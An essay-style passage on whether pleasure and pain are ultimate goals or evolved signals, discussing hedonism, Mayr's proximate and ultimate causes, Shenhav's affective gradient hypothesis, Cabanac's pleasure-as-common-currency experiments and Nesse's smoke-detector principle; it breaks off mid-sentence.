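# Whether pleasure and pain are ultimate goals or instrumental signals, and how feelings relate to prediction

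## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Pleasure and pain are the most familiar examples of affect, the general word for states that feel good or bad, which also covers emotions and moods. How good or bad a state feels is its valence. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists have long argued about the role these states play. A tradition that goes back to Epicurus holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and some of its followers, including Jeremy Bentham, added that pleasure and pain are the only things that motivate anyone. From an evolutionary perspective, the feelings look like means of steering an animal towards survival and reproduction, because animals that found injury painful and food pleasant presumably left more offspring than animals that did not. A third position is that feelings began as signals and became goals. Some theories that connect feeling with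 prediction treat feelings as prediction errors, while others treat emotions as forecasts of future feelings.

### One burn and three questions

A cook puts her hand on a stove ring she believes is cold, but it is hot. She snatches her hand away, swears, and holds it under the tap for ten minutes. For weeks afterwards, she checks the dial before reaching across the stove.

Why animals like her feel pain when something burns them is a question about evolution. The usual answer is that pain made her ancestors pull away from heat and avoid it later, and that those who did so left more descendants. This answer appeals to fitness, an organism's expected contribution to later generations. A second question is what she ultimately wants as she stands at the tap. She may want only for the hurting to stop, or she may want a working hand, or both. A third question is whether the hurting itself is bad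 for her or only the damage it indicates.

The answer about evolution can't settle the other two questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes an argument for this from the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Natural selection could well give parents a desire for their children's welfare for its own sake, because parents with that desire leave more descendants. It would be a mistake to infer from this explanation that the parents' motive is to leave more descendants. Similarly, pain may exist because it protected tissue, even though the cook at the tap isn't thinking about tissue.

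Knowing that a feeling is useful also doesn't settle whether it is good or bad in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, the pain of being bitten once can be bad in itself and still do good by making the victim wary enough to avoid more pain. What the cook wants doesn't settle what is good for her either, since people want many things that harm them.

### Two kinds of cause

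The zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, distinguished functional biologists, who ask how a structure works, from evolutionary biologists, who ask why it exists. He warned that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", and held that evolutionary biologists mean the historical "how come?". His warning applies to pain too. Saying what the cook's pain is "for" is shorthand for a history of which ancestors survived, since nobody designed the pain with a purpose.

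Mayr's main example was a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire that flew south on the night of 25 August. He offered four equally legitimate causes of its departure, none of which requires the bird to anticipate winter. One is ecological, since warblers eat insects and this one would have starved if it had stayed for the winter. Another is genetic, since the history of its species gave the bird a constitution that responds to the right stimuli in its environment. A third, more immediate cause is the effect of day length on the bird's hormones.

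Mayr distinguished "proximate" causes from "ultimate" ones. *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, a review of his argument fifty years on, equates proximate causes with immediate factors such as physiology, and ultimate causes with evolutionary explanations such as natural selection. Mayr held that the two answer different questions and are not alternatives. Most biologists still accept this, though the review finds that the distinction has had bad effects as well as good ones and connects it with current disputes over development and cooperation. Philosophers use "ultimate" differently, to describe desires. An ultimate desire is a present state of someone's mind, which makes it one of Mayr's proximate causes. The terms "evolutionary cause" and "immediate cause" avoid this confusion.

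Two other birds in Mayr's paper show that similar evolutionary causes can work through different immediate ones. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, but seeks out other young cowbirds as soon as it is independent, without ever having seen one. A gosling accepts the first moving object it can follow as its parent. Both behaviours usually put the young bird with its own kind, but the cowbird inherits its target and the gosling has to acquire one. A biologist who knew only that recognising its own kind had helped each bird's ancestors could not say what either bird was tracking. Likewise, we cannot tell what the cook is after just from knowing that pain helped the cook's ancestors avoid injury.

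### Wanting something for its own sake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes instrumental from ultimate desires by whether they arise from practical reasoning, the process in which a desire and a belief produce a further desire. A person who wants an espresso, and believes that the best place to get one is on Main Street, comes to want to go to Main Street. This new desire is instrumental because she has it as a result of thinking that satisfying it will get her something else she wants. Not every desire can arise this way, or the chain would run in a circle or go on forever. An ultimate desire does not arise this way, and the person wants its object for its own sake. The philosopher Chris Heathwood (2006) gives an example in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*. He wants to walk into the pub to order a beer, to order it so that he can drink it, and to drink it so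 that he can taste it, but he can give no further reason for wanting to taste it.

Another of Heathwood's examples bears more closely on pain. He cleans a fresh wound with rubbing alcohol and wants to feel the painful sting, but only as a sign that the alcohol is working. Strictly speaking, the sting isn't even a means, since the alcohol does the disinfecting, so "instrumental" is a slightly loose word for the value of a signal. A feeling can matter because of what it causes, as the cook's pain does when it makes her more careful, or because of what it indicates, as the sting does.

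A person can also want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The cook may want relief because the pain feels awful and also because she has dinner to finish. Sober and Wilson's definition of an instrumental desire, which the philosopher John Brunero quotes, excludes her desire because it covers only what someone wants "solely as a means".

Even if she does want relief for its own sake, Christine Korsgaard (1996) gives grounds for denying that pain is therefore bad in itself. Korsgaard's essay *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separates two distinctions that philosophers had often run together by treating "intrinsic" and "instrumental" as opposites. The first is between valuing something as an end and valuing it as a means, which are ways people value things. The second is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic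 value, which comes from some other source.

Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the separation but amends it. Her examples show that the kind of value a thing has can differ from the way people value it. Money has only instrumental value, but the miser values it for its own sake. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone valued it at all. A man may treasure his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, and so value it neither as an end nor as a means. On Langton's account of Kant, happiness is logically like the miser's money: everyone values happiness for its own sake, but this doesn't prove that happiness has intrinsic value, or any value. Kant thought happiness was good only when accompanied by a good will.

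Korsgaard's best-known example is more contentious. People who want a mink coat would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, so they seem to value the coat partly as an end. Yet its value depends on how human bodies respond to cold, and on economics and symbolism. Miles Tucker objects in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that the coat cannot have value as an end, because such value is supposed to be underived. If the coat has this value because it is useful, and it is useful because something else is good, then its value derives from that other thing. Tucker would say that such objects have sentimental value.

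If the objection works, it counts against the view that a useful signal could become good in itself *because* it is useful. Someone could still hold that pleasure exists because it is useful but is good because of how it feels. The objection also doesn't affect Korsgaard's more modest point, since the miser is enough to show that valuing something as an end does not give it value in itself.

Calling something "good" can also mean either that it is good for a person or that it is a good thing that the person has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a villain named John who is in excellent health. Someone could agree that John's health is good for him but deny that it is a good thing that he has it. The question about the cook concerns the first meaning, since it is about what is bad for her.

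### The parts of a pain

Her pain also has parts, and the arguments about signals apply to some of them more than others. Murat Aydede (2023) reports in *Pain and Pleasure* that the International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. Nociception, by contrast, is the detection of actual or threatened damage by specialised nerve endings and the pathways connected to them. It can occur without felt pain, and a person can feel pain when there is no damage.

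Since the 1960s, researchers have divided the experience of pain into a sensory side and an affective side. The sensory side is what the cook feels in her fingertips, which is something hot and sharp, of a certain strength, starting now. The affective side is the unpleasantness of that sensation and the urge to do something about it. The two normally occur together, but people with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report pains that do not bother them.

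Aydede further divides the affective side. In his example, a patient whose lymph cancer has been in remission for three years presses on a sore new lump under the arm. The press hurts for a moment, and then the patient feels dread, which is far worse. The hurt depends directly on the sensation, while the dread depends on what the patient takes the lump to mean and would presumably lift if a doctor explained that the lump was harmless.

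Pleasure has a similar structure, except that the body has no receptors dedicated to it. A sensory pleasure is a sensation, such as a taste or a touch, together with positive affect. Other pleasures depend little on sensation. Aydede imagines a strawberry farmer who is sick of strawberries, bites into one, and is delighted because the taste means that the crop is ready to sell early.

Everyone in the debate can accept that nociception carries information about the body and that the farmer's delight is a response to news. The hard question is whether the unpleasantness of the burn also matters only for what it indicates and does.

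Philosophers disagree about what this pleasantness or unpleasantness is. On felt-quality accounts, pleasure is a feeling, or a tone that many experiences share, and a person knows it by having it. Henry Sidgwick looked for a quality common to all his pleasures and found none, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) cautions that introspection may be especially poor at detecting affect. On attitude accounts, pleasures have in common the subject's attitude toward them. For Heathwood, roughly, a sensation is a pleasure when the person who has it wants it for its own sake. Functional accounts identify affect by its role in the mind, and Aydede mentions the proposal that it is a kind of "teaching signal" from which an animal learns what to want.

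The argument depends on which of these accounts is right. If Heathwood is right, being wanted for its own sake is what makes a sensation a pleasure, so it is no discovery that people want sensory pleasures in this way. If affect is by nature a teaching signal, it follows that pleasure is a signal, and the open question is whether it is anything more.

### The views and the questions they answer

Motivational hedonism is the psychological claim that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. Its defenders accept that people want food, esteem or knowledge, but say they want these only because they expect pleasure from them. Heathwood notes that most defenders consider this a contingent fact about human beings that experiments must establish, rather than a necessary truth. Value hedonism is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself.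 Bentham asserted both claims in the first two sentences of one book, which may be part of the reason people confuse them. The signal view, that pleasure and pain matter only for what they indicate and bring about, is also a claim about value, though its supporters usually start from an evolutionary account of pleasure and pain.

| View | Question it answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational hedonism | What does the agent ultimately want? | Its own pleasure and freedom from pain, and nothing else |
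| Value hedonism | What is good or bad for the agent? | In itself, only pleasure is good and only pain is bad |
| Signal view | What is good or bad for the agent? | Feelings count only for what they indicate and bring about |
| Signals that became goals | How does the evolutionary origin of feelings bear on what agents want? | Feelings evolved as guides, and agents came to seek them for their own sake |

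Value hedonism and the signal view contradict each other, but motivational hedonism is compatible with either. Someone could hold that people pursue only pleasure and that pleasure is valuable only as a guide. People would then be treating a means as an end, as a miser does with money.

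## The case that pleasure and pain are the ultimate goals

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham called pain and pleasure the "two sovereign masters" of mankind, which determine both what people do and what they ought to do. He thought that trying to resist their influence would only confirm it. In his view, a monk who fasted to prove him wrong would be enjoying the defiance or avoiding something he dreaded more than hunger.

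John Stuart Mill took over Bentham's theory and argued in *Utilitarianism* that it can't be proved in the ordinary way. We prove that medicine is good by showing that it leads to health, but we can't prove in the same way that health is good. Proofs of this kind have to end at something people accept as good without proof. Mill thought this was happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. In the chapter *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, he called happiness the only thing desirable as an end. His evidence was that people desire it and ultimately desire nothing else.

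Mill therefore rested a claim about value on a claim about motivation. If people ultimately desire other things too, he loses his evidence that happiness is the only end. Even if they ultimately desire only happiness, Langton's miser is still a problem for him, since people can want something for its own sake when it has no value in itself. Hedonists do better to argue for the two claims separately.

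### A single desire behind every action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for motivational hedonism based on the theory's simplicity. People sometimes act for the sake of pleasure or relief, and with a little ingenuity we can explain everything else they do in the same way. The cook with the burnt hand finishes making dinner because she will enjoy the praise, and she checks the dial because she dreads another burn. A theory with one kind of ultimate desire is simpler than one with several, so we should prefer it.

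But simplicity is only one of the things we want from a theory, and the argument doesn't show whether the hedonist's explanations are true. The same reasoning works for other theories. People sometimes act to survive, to improve themselves or to look after those close to them, and a determined theorist could describe every action as serving any one of these goals. Each of these theories would be as simple as hedonism, and they can't all be right.

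Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, pointed out that people desire esteem and knowledge, and David Hume added fame, vengeance and the happiness of others. None of these is one's own pleasure. Hedonists usually reply that people want such things only for the pleasure they expect. This reply makes hedonism consistent with the examples, but it isn't evidence for hedonism.

Other examples are harder for hedonists to explain. A soldier chooses a painful death to save his comrades. A dying woman fights to stay alive although she knows she has much pain and little or no pleasure ahead. A hedonist can say that the soldier expects a joyful afterlife, or wants half a second of feeling heroic, but being able to tell such a story is no reason to believe it. Hedonists would have to show in every case that their explanation is more plausible than the obvious one.

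The reviewer of *The Moral Psychology Handbook* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it odd that so many people treat egoism as the default theory of motivation. Egoism is the view that people ultimately pursue only their own interests, and motivational hedonism is one form of it. The reviewer adds that if Stephen Stich and his co-authors are right, neither evolutionary theory nor the science of the mind offers any serious evidence for egoism. Sober and Wilson go further and argue that evolution probably gave parents ultimate desires beyond self-interest.

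### Affect as the only driver of motivated behaviour

The psychologist Amitai Shenhav (2024) proposes a mechanism that would suit a motivational hedonist in *The affective gradient hypothesis*. In most models of decision-making, the brain estimates how much reward each option would bring and picks the option with the highest estimate. Feelings are by-products of the estimates in some of these models. In others, they are signals from which the brain learns the estimates, influences on the estimates, or a separate source of impulses. Shenhav thinks affect is the only kind of value that drives action, so the separate estimates are unnecessary.

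On his account, people constantly bring to mind situations they might end up in, and each situation carries some affect, however faint or brief. The affect is more salient when the situation seems likely, close or vivid. Every available action makes some of these situations more likely and others less so. People's actions take them towards situations where they expect to feel better and away from those where they expect to feel worse. The "gradient" is the slope from worse expected feelings to better ones.

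Shenhav's main example is someone writing a grant application. Winning the grant would feel wonderful, but it is remote and uncertain, so the thought of missing the deadline may do more to keep her working. She is also getting hungry and has an unread email. She keeps writing as long as the prospect of missing the deadline influences her most, and stops for lunch when hunger becomes stronger.

Most models of goal-directed behaviour explain how people pursue a goal, but not why they have that goal rather than another. Shenhav argues that people don't need to select goals at all. On this view, when someone is writing a grant application, "finishing the application" describes what her expected feelings are making her do. Her brain also doesn't need a common currency, a single scale for comparing unlike options such as lunch and a grant, because each expected feeling can influence her actions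 directly.

Shenhav's claim covers only "motivated behaviour", which excludes reflexes and some habits, but he counts even nearly neutral states as affect. *Affect is the Evaluative Context for the Brain's Shifting Goals* (2025) notes that researchers do not agree on what affect is. With a loose enough definition, it would be hard to find any deliberate action without affect, and the hypothesis would be hard to test. Shenhav leaves open how much motivated behaviour could continue without affect, and whether people try to maximise good feeling or to keep their feelings near a set level. If they do the latter, they are not pursuing as much pleasure as possible, which is what hedonists usually suppose people do.

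Some evidence suggests that expected feelings matter a great deal. Hadi (2026), in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, reports a talk in which Shenhav described a student's study of everyday goals. Participants listed their goals for the coming day and rated how good or bad the outcome would be if they completed each one and if they did not. The badness of not completing a goal was a better predictor of whether they pursued it than the goodness of completing it. According to *The hedonic expectancy gap* (2026), recent meta-analyses find that anticipated feelings often predict people's intentions at least as well as their beliefs about an action's usefulness do. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) also reports results consistent with theories like Shenhav's, though its experiment used money as the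 incentive and did not set out to test them.

These findings don't show that feelings are what people ultimately want. A mother who cares about her daughter's exam will expect to feel dreadful if her daughter fails, and this expectation will predict how much she helps. That would be true whether her ultimate goal was to avoid feeling dreadful or for her daughter to pass.

Goals could also shape feelings. On goal-directed theories of emotion, affect depends on how far a person is from a goal and how likely she thinks she is to reach it. *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (2026) builds a simulated agent on this principle. In one task, the agent threw a die, aiming for a target number. When only the target counted as success, the agent's affect stayed at a negative baseline for every other result. When near misses counted as partial success, its affect rose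 with the number it threw. In a second task, the agent moved along a corridor towards a goal. In the version where it tracked both distance and likelihood, its affect was highest just before it arrived.

The simulation shows that one can compute something like affect from goals, but the modellers had to supply the goals. Shenhav would ask where a person's goals come from. He in turn has to explain why some situations feel good and others bad, which he lists among his open questions. Goal-directed theorists can also treat feeling good as one goal among several. *Why goal-directed cycles still explain most phenomena called emotions* (2026) responds to a commentary by Stussi and colleagues, who emphasise goals related to knowledge.

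Even if affect drives all motivated behaviour, motivational hedonism may still be false. In *Human Motives*, Peter Carruthers (2024) agrees with Shenhav that people decide by imagining their options and responding with feeling. But on his account the feeling becomes part of how a person represents the option, making it attractive or repellent. She doesn't also have to believe that the option will bring her pleasure later. The soldier may find the thought of his comrades surviving attractive and the thought of abandoning them unbearable, and act on this without expecting to enjoy anything.

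Carruthers argues that pleasure represents its object as good, somewhat as vision represents a tomato as red. On this view, people can have as many kinds of ultimate motive as there are things they see as good, including other people's welfare. He thinks motivational hedonism would follow if pleasure were instead an intrinsically good property of experience. Shenhav's theory is closer to hedonism, because he says people act to improve their own expected affect. To decide between the two theories, we would need to know whether the brain treats the feeling evoked by imagining an outcome as a forecast of a later feeling or as an evaluation of the outcome. The studies above don't distinguish between these possibilities.

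### From feeling good to being good

Value hedonists don't need any of this to be settled, because they can argue from experience instead. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, gives an argument with three premises:

1. The reliability of a way of forming beliefs is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true. If it produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 are true, we should give the next one a probability of 95.4%, unless we know something more about it.
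2. Introspection is reliable when it leads people to believe that pleasure is good.
3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable unless it starts from moral beliefs that are already true.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

He supports the second premise by arguing that people can reliably learn what their experiences are like through introspection. Someone who attends to a sound notices its volume, and Sinhababu thinks that someone who attends to a pleasure notices its goodness in the same way. He compares this to Galileo, who trusted his telescope when he looked at the moons of Jupiter because he knew it was accurate for distant objects on Earth. For the third premise, he points to how much people disagree about morality. Many societies have thought genocide permissible, and ways of forming beliefs that lead to such conflicting results must often be wrong.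 He also uses evolutionary debunking, the argument that natural selection shaped moral beliefs for fitness rather than truth.

The second premise is the most doubtful. An opponent can accept that people who attend to a pleasure find that it feels good, but ask whether "feels good" means anything more than "feels pleasant". If it doesn't, introspection has given them only a belief about how the experience feels. Their further belief that pleasantness is good must come from somewhere else, and by Sinhababu's third premise they should distrust it. Sinhababu warns that doubting introspection would lead to a bizarre scepticism about one's own experiences, but the opponent doubts only that introspection can detect goodness. Galileo's telescope was a good guide to Jupiter's moons because moons, like ships, are visible objects, whereas the two sides disagree about whether goodness is an observable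 feature of experience.

The word "only" in the conclusion is also hard to justify. If our other moral beliefs are unreliable, we don't know whether friendship or knowledge is good in itself, but that isn't evidence that they aren't. Sinhababu appeals to simplicity for the further claim that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, as scientists concluded that water is H2O without testing all water. But chemists had tested many samples by reliable methods. On Sinhababu's view, we have no reliable method for testing whether friendship is good, so failing to find goodness there tells us little.

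His second argument doesn't rely on introspection. He says that calling something good means saying it should please every possible being with moral feelings. He interprets "should" as accuracy, so good things are those that make everyone's pleasure accurate. Different things please different people, so he argues that pleasure can be accurate for everyone only if it represents pleasure itself, much as a quotation represents the words inside it. Most philosophers would reject the first step of this argument, since they think moral concepts are about how people should act rather than how they should feel.

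In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that pleasantness is good by definition. She asks us to imagine a scientist who lists all the qualities of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain, which the scientist can only describe as "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that an accurate description of experience already includes value. On her view, to be intrinsically good is just to have the first of these qualities.

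G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this kind because "Is pleasure good?" seems to be an open question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" doesn't. Rawlette replies that "good" has several meanings. Someone who says that not all pleasures are good may mean that some have bad effects or are bad overall, which is compatible with her definition. She says it would be incoherent to call pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way. If someone saw no sense at all in which pleasure was intrinsically good, she would suspect that they meant some other feeling by "pleasure".

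This argument is less convincing to someone who agrees with Kant that happiness without a good will isn't good. Even if Kant was wrong, he seems to have been talking about the same feelings as everyone else. If so, pleasure's intrinsic goodness isn't true by definition, although it may still be true.

Rawlette is more persuasive on whether the badness of pain depends on our attitude to it. Korsgaard observed that pain is less horrible for someone who lies down and stops fighting it, even though the sensations haven't changed. Rawlette accepts that the badness lies in the affective side of pain, which drugs such as morphine can remove while the sensations remain. She argues that the affective side is a feeling and not just a tendency to avoid the sensations, since people sometimes pull away from harm by reflex without any conscious pain. She also argues that it can't be a plan to avoid them,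 because newborn babies seem to feel pain before they can make plans. These cases are good evidence that unpleasantness is a feeling, but they don't show that it is the same thing as intrinsic badness, which was Moore's question.

Goldstein (1989), in *Pleasure and pain*, holds that all pleasure is good in itself and all pain is bad in itself. On this view, a pleasure is good in itself even if it is undeserved or isn't accompanied by a good will. Goldstein thinks this principle is enough to refute relativism, the view that good and bad are always relative to a society. The principle isn't the same as value hedonism, because someone could accept it and also think that knowledge is good in itself.

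The hardest case for the principle is the pleasure of a torturer. Rawlette accepts that if it feels as good as the pleasure of nursing an injured bird, it has the same intrinsic value. She says the disposition to enjoy other people's suffering is what is terrible, because of the harm it leads to. One test of this explanation is a sadist who is permanently alone and can only fantasise. His disposition harms nobody, yet many people would still think his pleasure made things worse. Rawlette could reply that we feel revulsion because the trait is dangerous almost everywhere else, and that we find this reaction hard to set aside. That reply is reasonable, but someone who agrees with Kant can explain the revulsion more directly.

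Hedonists need a further argument to get from the claim that pleasure is good to the claim that nothing else is. Andrew Moore (2026) discusses recent attempts that start from an experience requirement or a resonance requirement. Roughly, the first is that nothing can be good for a person unless it affects her experience, and the second is that nothing can be good for her unless it appeals to her. Neither requirement is enough by itself to show that only pleasure is good. Understanding a proof affects a mathematician's experience and may delight her, but someone could think that the understanding is also part of what is good for her. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like, is a challenge to hedonism on this point.

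Another difficulty is that pleasures differ greatly. Mill allowed that some are better in quality and, as Gibbs (1986) explains, left the ranking of any two to people who know both. If nearly all of them would refuse to give up one pleasure for any amount of the other, Mill counts the first as more valuable. Hedonists then have to explain why the refusal reflects how good the pleasures feel, rather than a belief that thinking or friendship is worth more. Rawlette suggests that good experiences share one felt quality and bad experiences another. For the bad ones, she cites evidence that opiates relieve both physical pain and the distress of animals separated from their companions. This makes a shared quality more plausible, but two feelings can depend on the same brain chemistry without feeling alike.

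*Hedonism reconsidered — again* (2025) raises a different objection, that pleasure is a form of awareness of the good and so cannot be the only intrinsic good or the highest one. If a father's pleasure at his son's recovery is an awareness that the recovery is good, the recovery was good before he felt anything. A hedonist has to say that the father's pleasure is good whether or not it responds to anything good.

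### The paradox of hedonism

People who aim at pleasure often get less of it, which Henry Sidgwick called the "paradox of hedonism". A guest who keeps checking whether he is enjoying a party will probably enjoy it less than guests absorbed in conversation. Mill similarly wrote in his *Autobiography* that the only happy people are those who have their minds fixed on something other than their own happiness.

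Sidgwick thought that someone pursuing pleasure rationally would have to avoid focusing on it to some extent, but he didn't think this refuted hedonism. Value hedonism is a theory of what is good, and it doesn't imply that people should think about pleasure all the time. Trying hard to fall asleep tends to keep people awake, but that doesn't make sleep worthless. Anyone who complains that pleasure-seekers miss out on pleasure is also assuming that pleasure is worth having.

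Motivational hedonists can say that people ultimately want pleasure but are sometimes bad at getting it. They can also say that a person may pursue pleasure without thinking about it, as someone can drive home without thinking about home. Mill's advice is a bigger problem for them, because he recommended following an art or helping others as an end, not as a means. Anyone who follows this advice has an ultimate desire for something other than her own pleasure. A value hedonist can encourage such desires because they lead to more pleasure, but a motivational hedonist has to deny that anyone has them.

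## The case that pleasure and pain are only signals

Hedonists treat the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain as basic. Defenders of the signal view think evolution explains why animals have these feelings and why people mistake them for good and bad themselves. The biology is reasonably well supported, though parts of it are disputed. Using it to justify a claim about value is much harder.

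### How selection could produce feelings

An animal can't observe its own fitness, which depends on future matings and offspring, but it can detect things that have usually gone along with higher or lower fitness, such as a falling body temperature, an empty stomach, damaged skin or sugar on the tongue. Suppose some members of a population feel bad when their skin burns and move away from whatever makes them feel bad. They will survive more fires than the others and leave more offspring. If the offspring inherit the tendency, it will spread. After many generations, most of the population will have feelings that roughly track what helped and harmed their ancestors.

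The physiologist Michel Cabanac (1991) describes how closely some feelings follow the body's needs. People who are too cold find moderate heat on the skin pleasant, and people who are too hot find it unpleasant. Once their temperature is back to normal, they hardly care. When experimenters told volunteers to find the skin temperature that felt best, the equations for their choices were practically the same as those for shivering and sweating. The volunteers didn't need to know their own body temperature to regulate it.

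Other feelings are cruder guides. *Levels of Valence* (Shuman, Sander and Scherer, 2013) points out that sugar is easy to detect but only a rough indicator of what is worth eating. *The Two Facets of Pleasure* (Sizer, 2013) mentions people's "now dangerous love of fat, sweet, and salt". Sizer also reports that mammals, reptiles and a species of roundworm have similar reward pathways, which suggests that these pathways are very old but doesn't show that roundworms feel pleasure.

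Selection also determined which things hurt and which feel good. According to an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, it is easier for a body to make fire painful than to make everything except fire pleasant. The essay quotes Len Schubert, who described a problem with robots that learn only from pleasure in a comment on Marvin Minsky's book *The Emotion Machine*. A robot that enjoys looking after an injured leg will try to get injured, and one that enjoys escaping injury will look for dangerous situations to escape from.

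The least certain part of this story is whether selection favoured the feelings themselves. In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich (2025) warns against assuming that every trait exists because it was useful. On some accounts, animals benefited from valence, the positive or negative sign a system gives its states. Conscious experience would then be a by-product, unless it and valence are parts of the same trait. William James thought pleasure matches benefit and pain matches harm too closely for feelings to have no effect, but this is hard to test because biologists have no agreed way of measuring consciousness in other species.

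### One scale for unlike needs

An animal that is cold, hungry and tired can't look for shelter, eat and sleep all at once, so its brain has to rank these needs. The biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued in 1975 that ranking them requires a common currency.

A common scale also gives an animal less to keep track of. It needs only ten values to compare ten kinds of goods, whereas without the scale it might need a separate exchange rate for each of the 45 pairs. If one kind of berry starts making the animal ill, the animal can lower one value instead of revising nine rates.

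Cabanac proposes that pleasure is the currency. He thinks people add up the pleasure each option brings, subtract the displeasure, and choose the option with the highest total. He tested this by collecting people's ratings in some sessions and their choices in others.

In one experiment, volunteers in swimsuits walked on a treadmill at 3 kilometres an hour in a climate-controlled room. The experimenters used five slopes, from level to 24%, and five air temperatures, from 5°C to 25°C. For each of the 25 combinations, the volunteers rated separately how the temperature and the exercise felt. The experimenters added the two ratings to map which combinations should feel best overall. In later sessions, they fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the volunteers adjust the other. The volunteers chose cool air when the slope was steep, and a steep slope when the air was cold. After an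 hour, their choices fell in the pleasant parts of the map. These choices also made physiological sense, since the volunteers generated more heat by walking when the air was colder.

A second treadmill experiment tested how people trade off discomfort in the chest against discomfort in the legs. Volunteers had to climb 300 metres, choosing the slope when the experimenters set the speed, and the speed when they set the slope. The volunteers chose combinations of speed and slope that kept their total discomfort the same, and they worked at a roughly constant rate.

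In *Money versus pain* (1986), Cabanac tested whether the theory extended beyond bodily needs. He paid ten healthy men to sit against a wall without a seat. Their thighs began to hurt after about 15 seconds on average, and the pain then rose steadily. Each man did this six times, once for a lump sum and five times for a rate between 0.2 and 7.8 francs per 20 seconds. The men held out longer for more money, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the payment. Each rate was two and a half times the one below it, and each increase added roughly the same amount of time.

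This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cabanac measured the pain but only assumed that the men stopped when it outweighed the pleasure of the money they expected. His later experiment with a video game is better, because the volunteers rated both pleasure and discomfort. Twelve people rated the pleasure of playing in one session, and in another they rated their discomfort as the room cooled from 25°C to 7°C over an hour. In a third session they played while the room cooled, and could leave whenever they liked. Cabanac predicted that they would leave when the two earlier ratings added up to zero. The correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.98, although people tended to stay a few minutes longer than predicted.

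Cabanac also found that rats with ordinary food in a warm shelter would run 16 metres through air at -15°C for tastier food, and some got frostbite. He interprets this as weighing the cold against the pleasure of the food, but the rats couldn't rate their pleasure. It would be circular to infer their pleasure from their choices and then use it to explain those choices.

Even the human ratings leave some doubt about what drove the choices. A volunteer who gives a video game a high rating may be reporting how much she wants to go on playing, in which case we would expect her to keep playing. The experiments show that people's ratings of unlike things can be added together to predict what they will do, but not that pleasure is the quantity the brain adds up.

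### Could the brain manage without a common currency?

Other results suggest that people's exchange rates between pain and money aren't stable. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* describes an experiment by Ivo Vlaev and colleagues, who gave volunteers money they could spend on avoiding electric shocks. How much the volunteers would pay depended strongly on how painful their recent shocks had been and how much cash they had in hand, but not on their overall wealth.

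Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, argues that the brain can use a common currency even though people's preference between two options can change when a third is added. Suppose people are equally divided between two job candidates, one with a better personality and the other with a better work ethic. If a third candidate very similar to the first applies, the first loses many supporters while the second keeps most of hers. Standard economic theory can't represent such preferences with one fixed scale. Sripada replies that the brain works out values at the time of choice, as attention moves from one feature to another. When people attend to personality, the two similar candidates both gain and split the choices, whereas only the second candidate gains when people attend to work ethic.

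Sripada accepts that animals could choose in other ways, such as by following fixed rules, repeating what they have done most often, or ranking options without representing how much better one is than another. If there were strong evidence that one of these methods explained some kinds of choices, the common currency view would be false for those choices.

The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv propose a different rival, a policy gradient method. In learning theory, reward is the number an agent receives at each step and is built to accumulate. An agent using this method stores only a tendency to perform each action, not an estimate of how much reward the action will bring. It strengthens or weakens each tendency according to the reward that follows. An agent that has learned to play rock, paper, scissors this way will play each move a third of the time, but that frequency doesn't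 measure how good the move is. Sripada replies that the agent still needed a single scale of reward to learn from, covering food, safety and everything else it is built to pursue, so it used a common currency during learning instead of during choice. This would suit a defender of the signal view, since pleasure could train an animal's habits without the animal consulting it every time it acts.

The brain also has several systems for guiding action, and their outputs may take different forms. One might estimate how good each option is, while another only recommends an action. Sripada suggests that the brain compares the systems instead of the options, based on how accurate, fast and demanding each has been. In studies he cites, people planned more carefully when accuracy earned larger rewards, but only on tasks where planning improved their results.

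Sripada concedes more about shortcuts. Someone choosing a flat might rule out every flat without a lift, then every flat far from a station, until only one is left. She never works out how good any flat is overall. But he argues that people learn which shortcuts to use from how well they have worked, so value still matters at an earlier stage.

These replies are plausible, but they make the theory broader and harder to refute than Cabanac's, because the currency can now operate when people choose, when they learn, or when they decide how to choose. Sripada also sets aside how value relates to felt pleasure, so he could be right that there is a common currency even if Cabanac is wrong that it is pleasure. Shuman and colleagues propose a compromise between one scale and several, in which people evaluate a situation in several ways at once and combine the results when they have to choose. This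 allows for mixed feelings, as when a woman finds her high heels both painful and pretty.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues that if pain is an alarm, selection should have made it produce many false alarms rather than making it accurate. He calls this the smoke-detector principle, because a detector that goes off whenever someone burns the toast is much better than one that misses a fire.

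Nesse's rule, printed in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), covers all-or-nothing defences such as vomiting and panic. A defence is worth using whenever it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. With one possible harm, whose probability is the same either way, the rule is:

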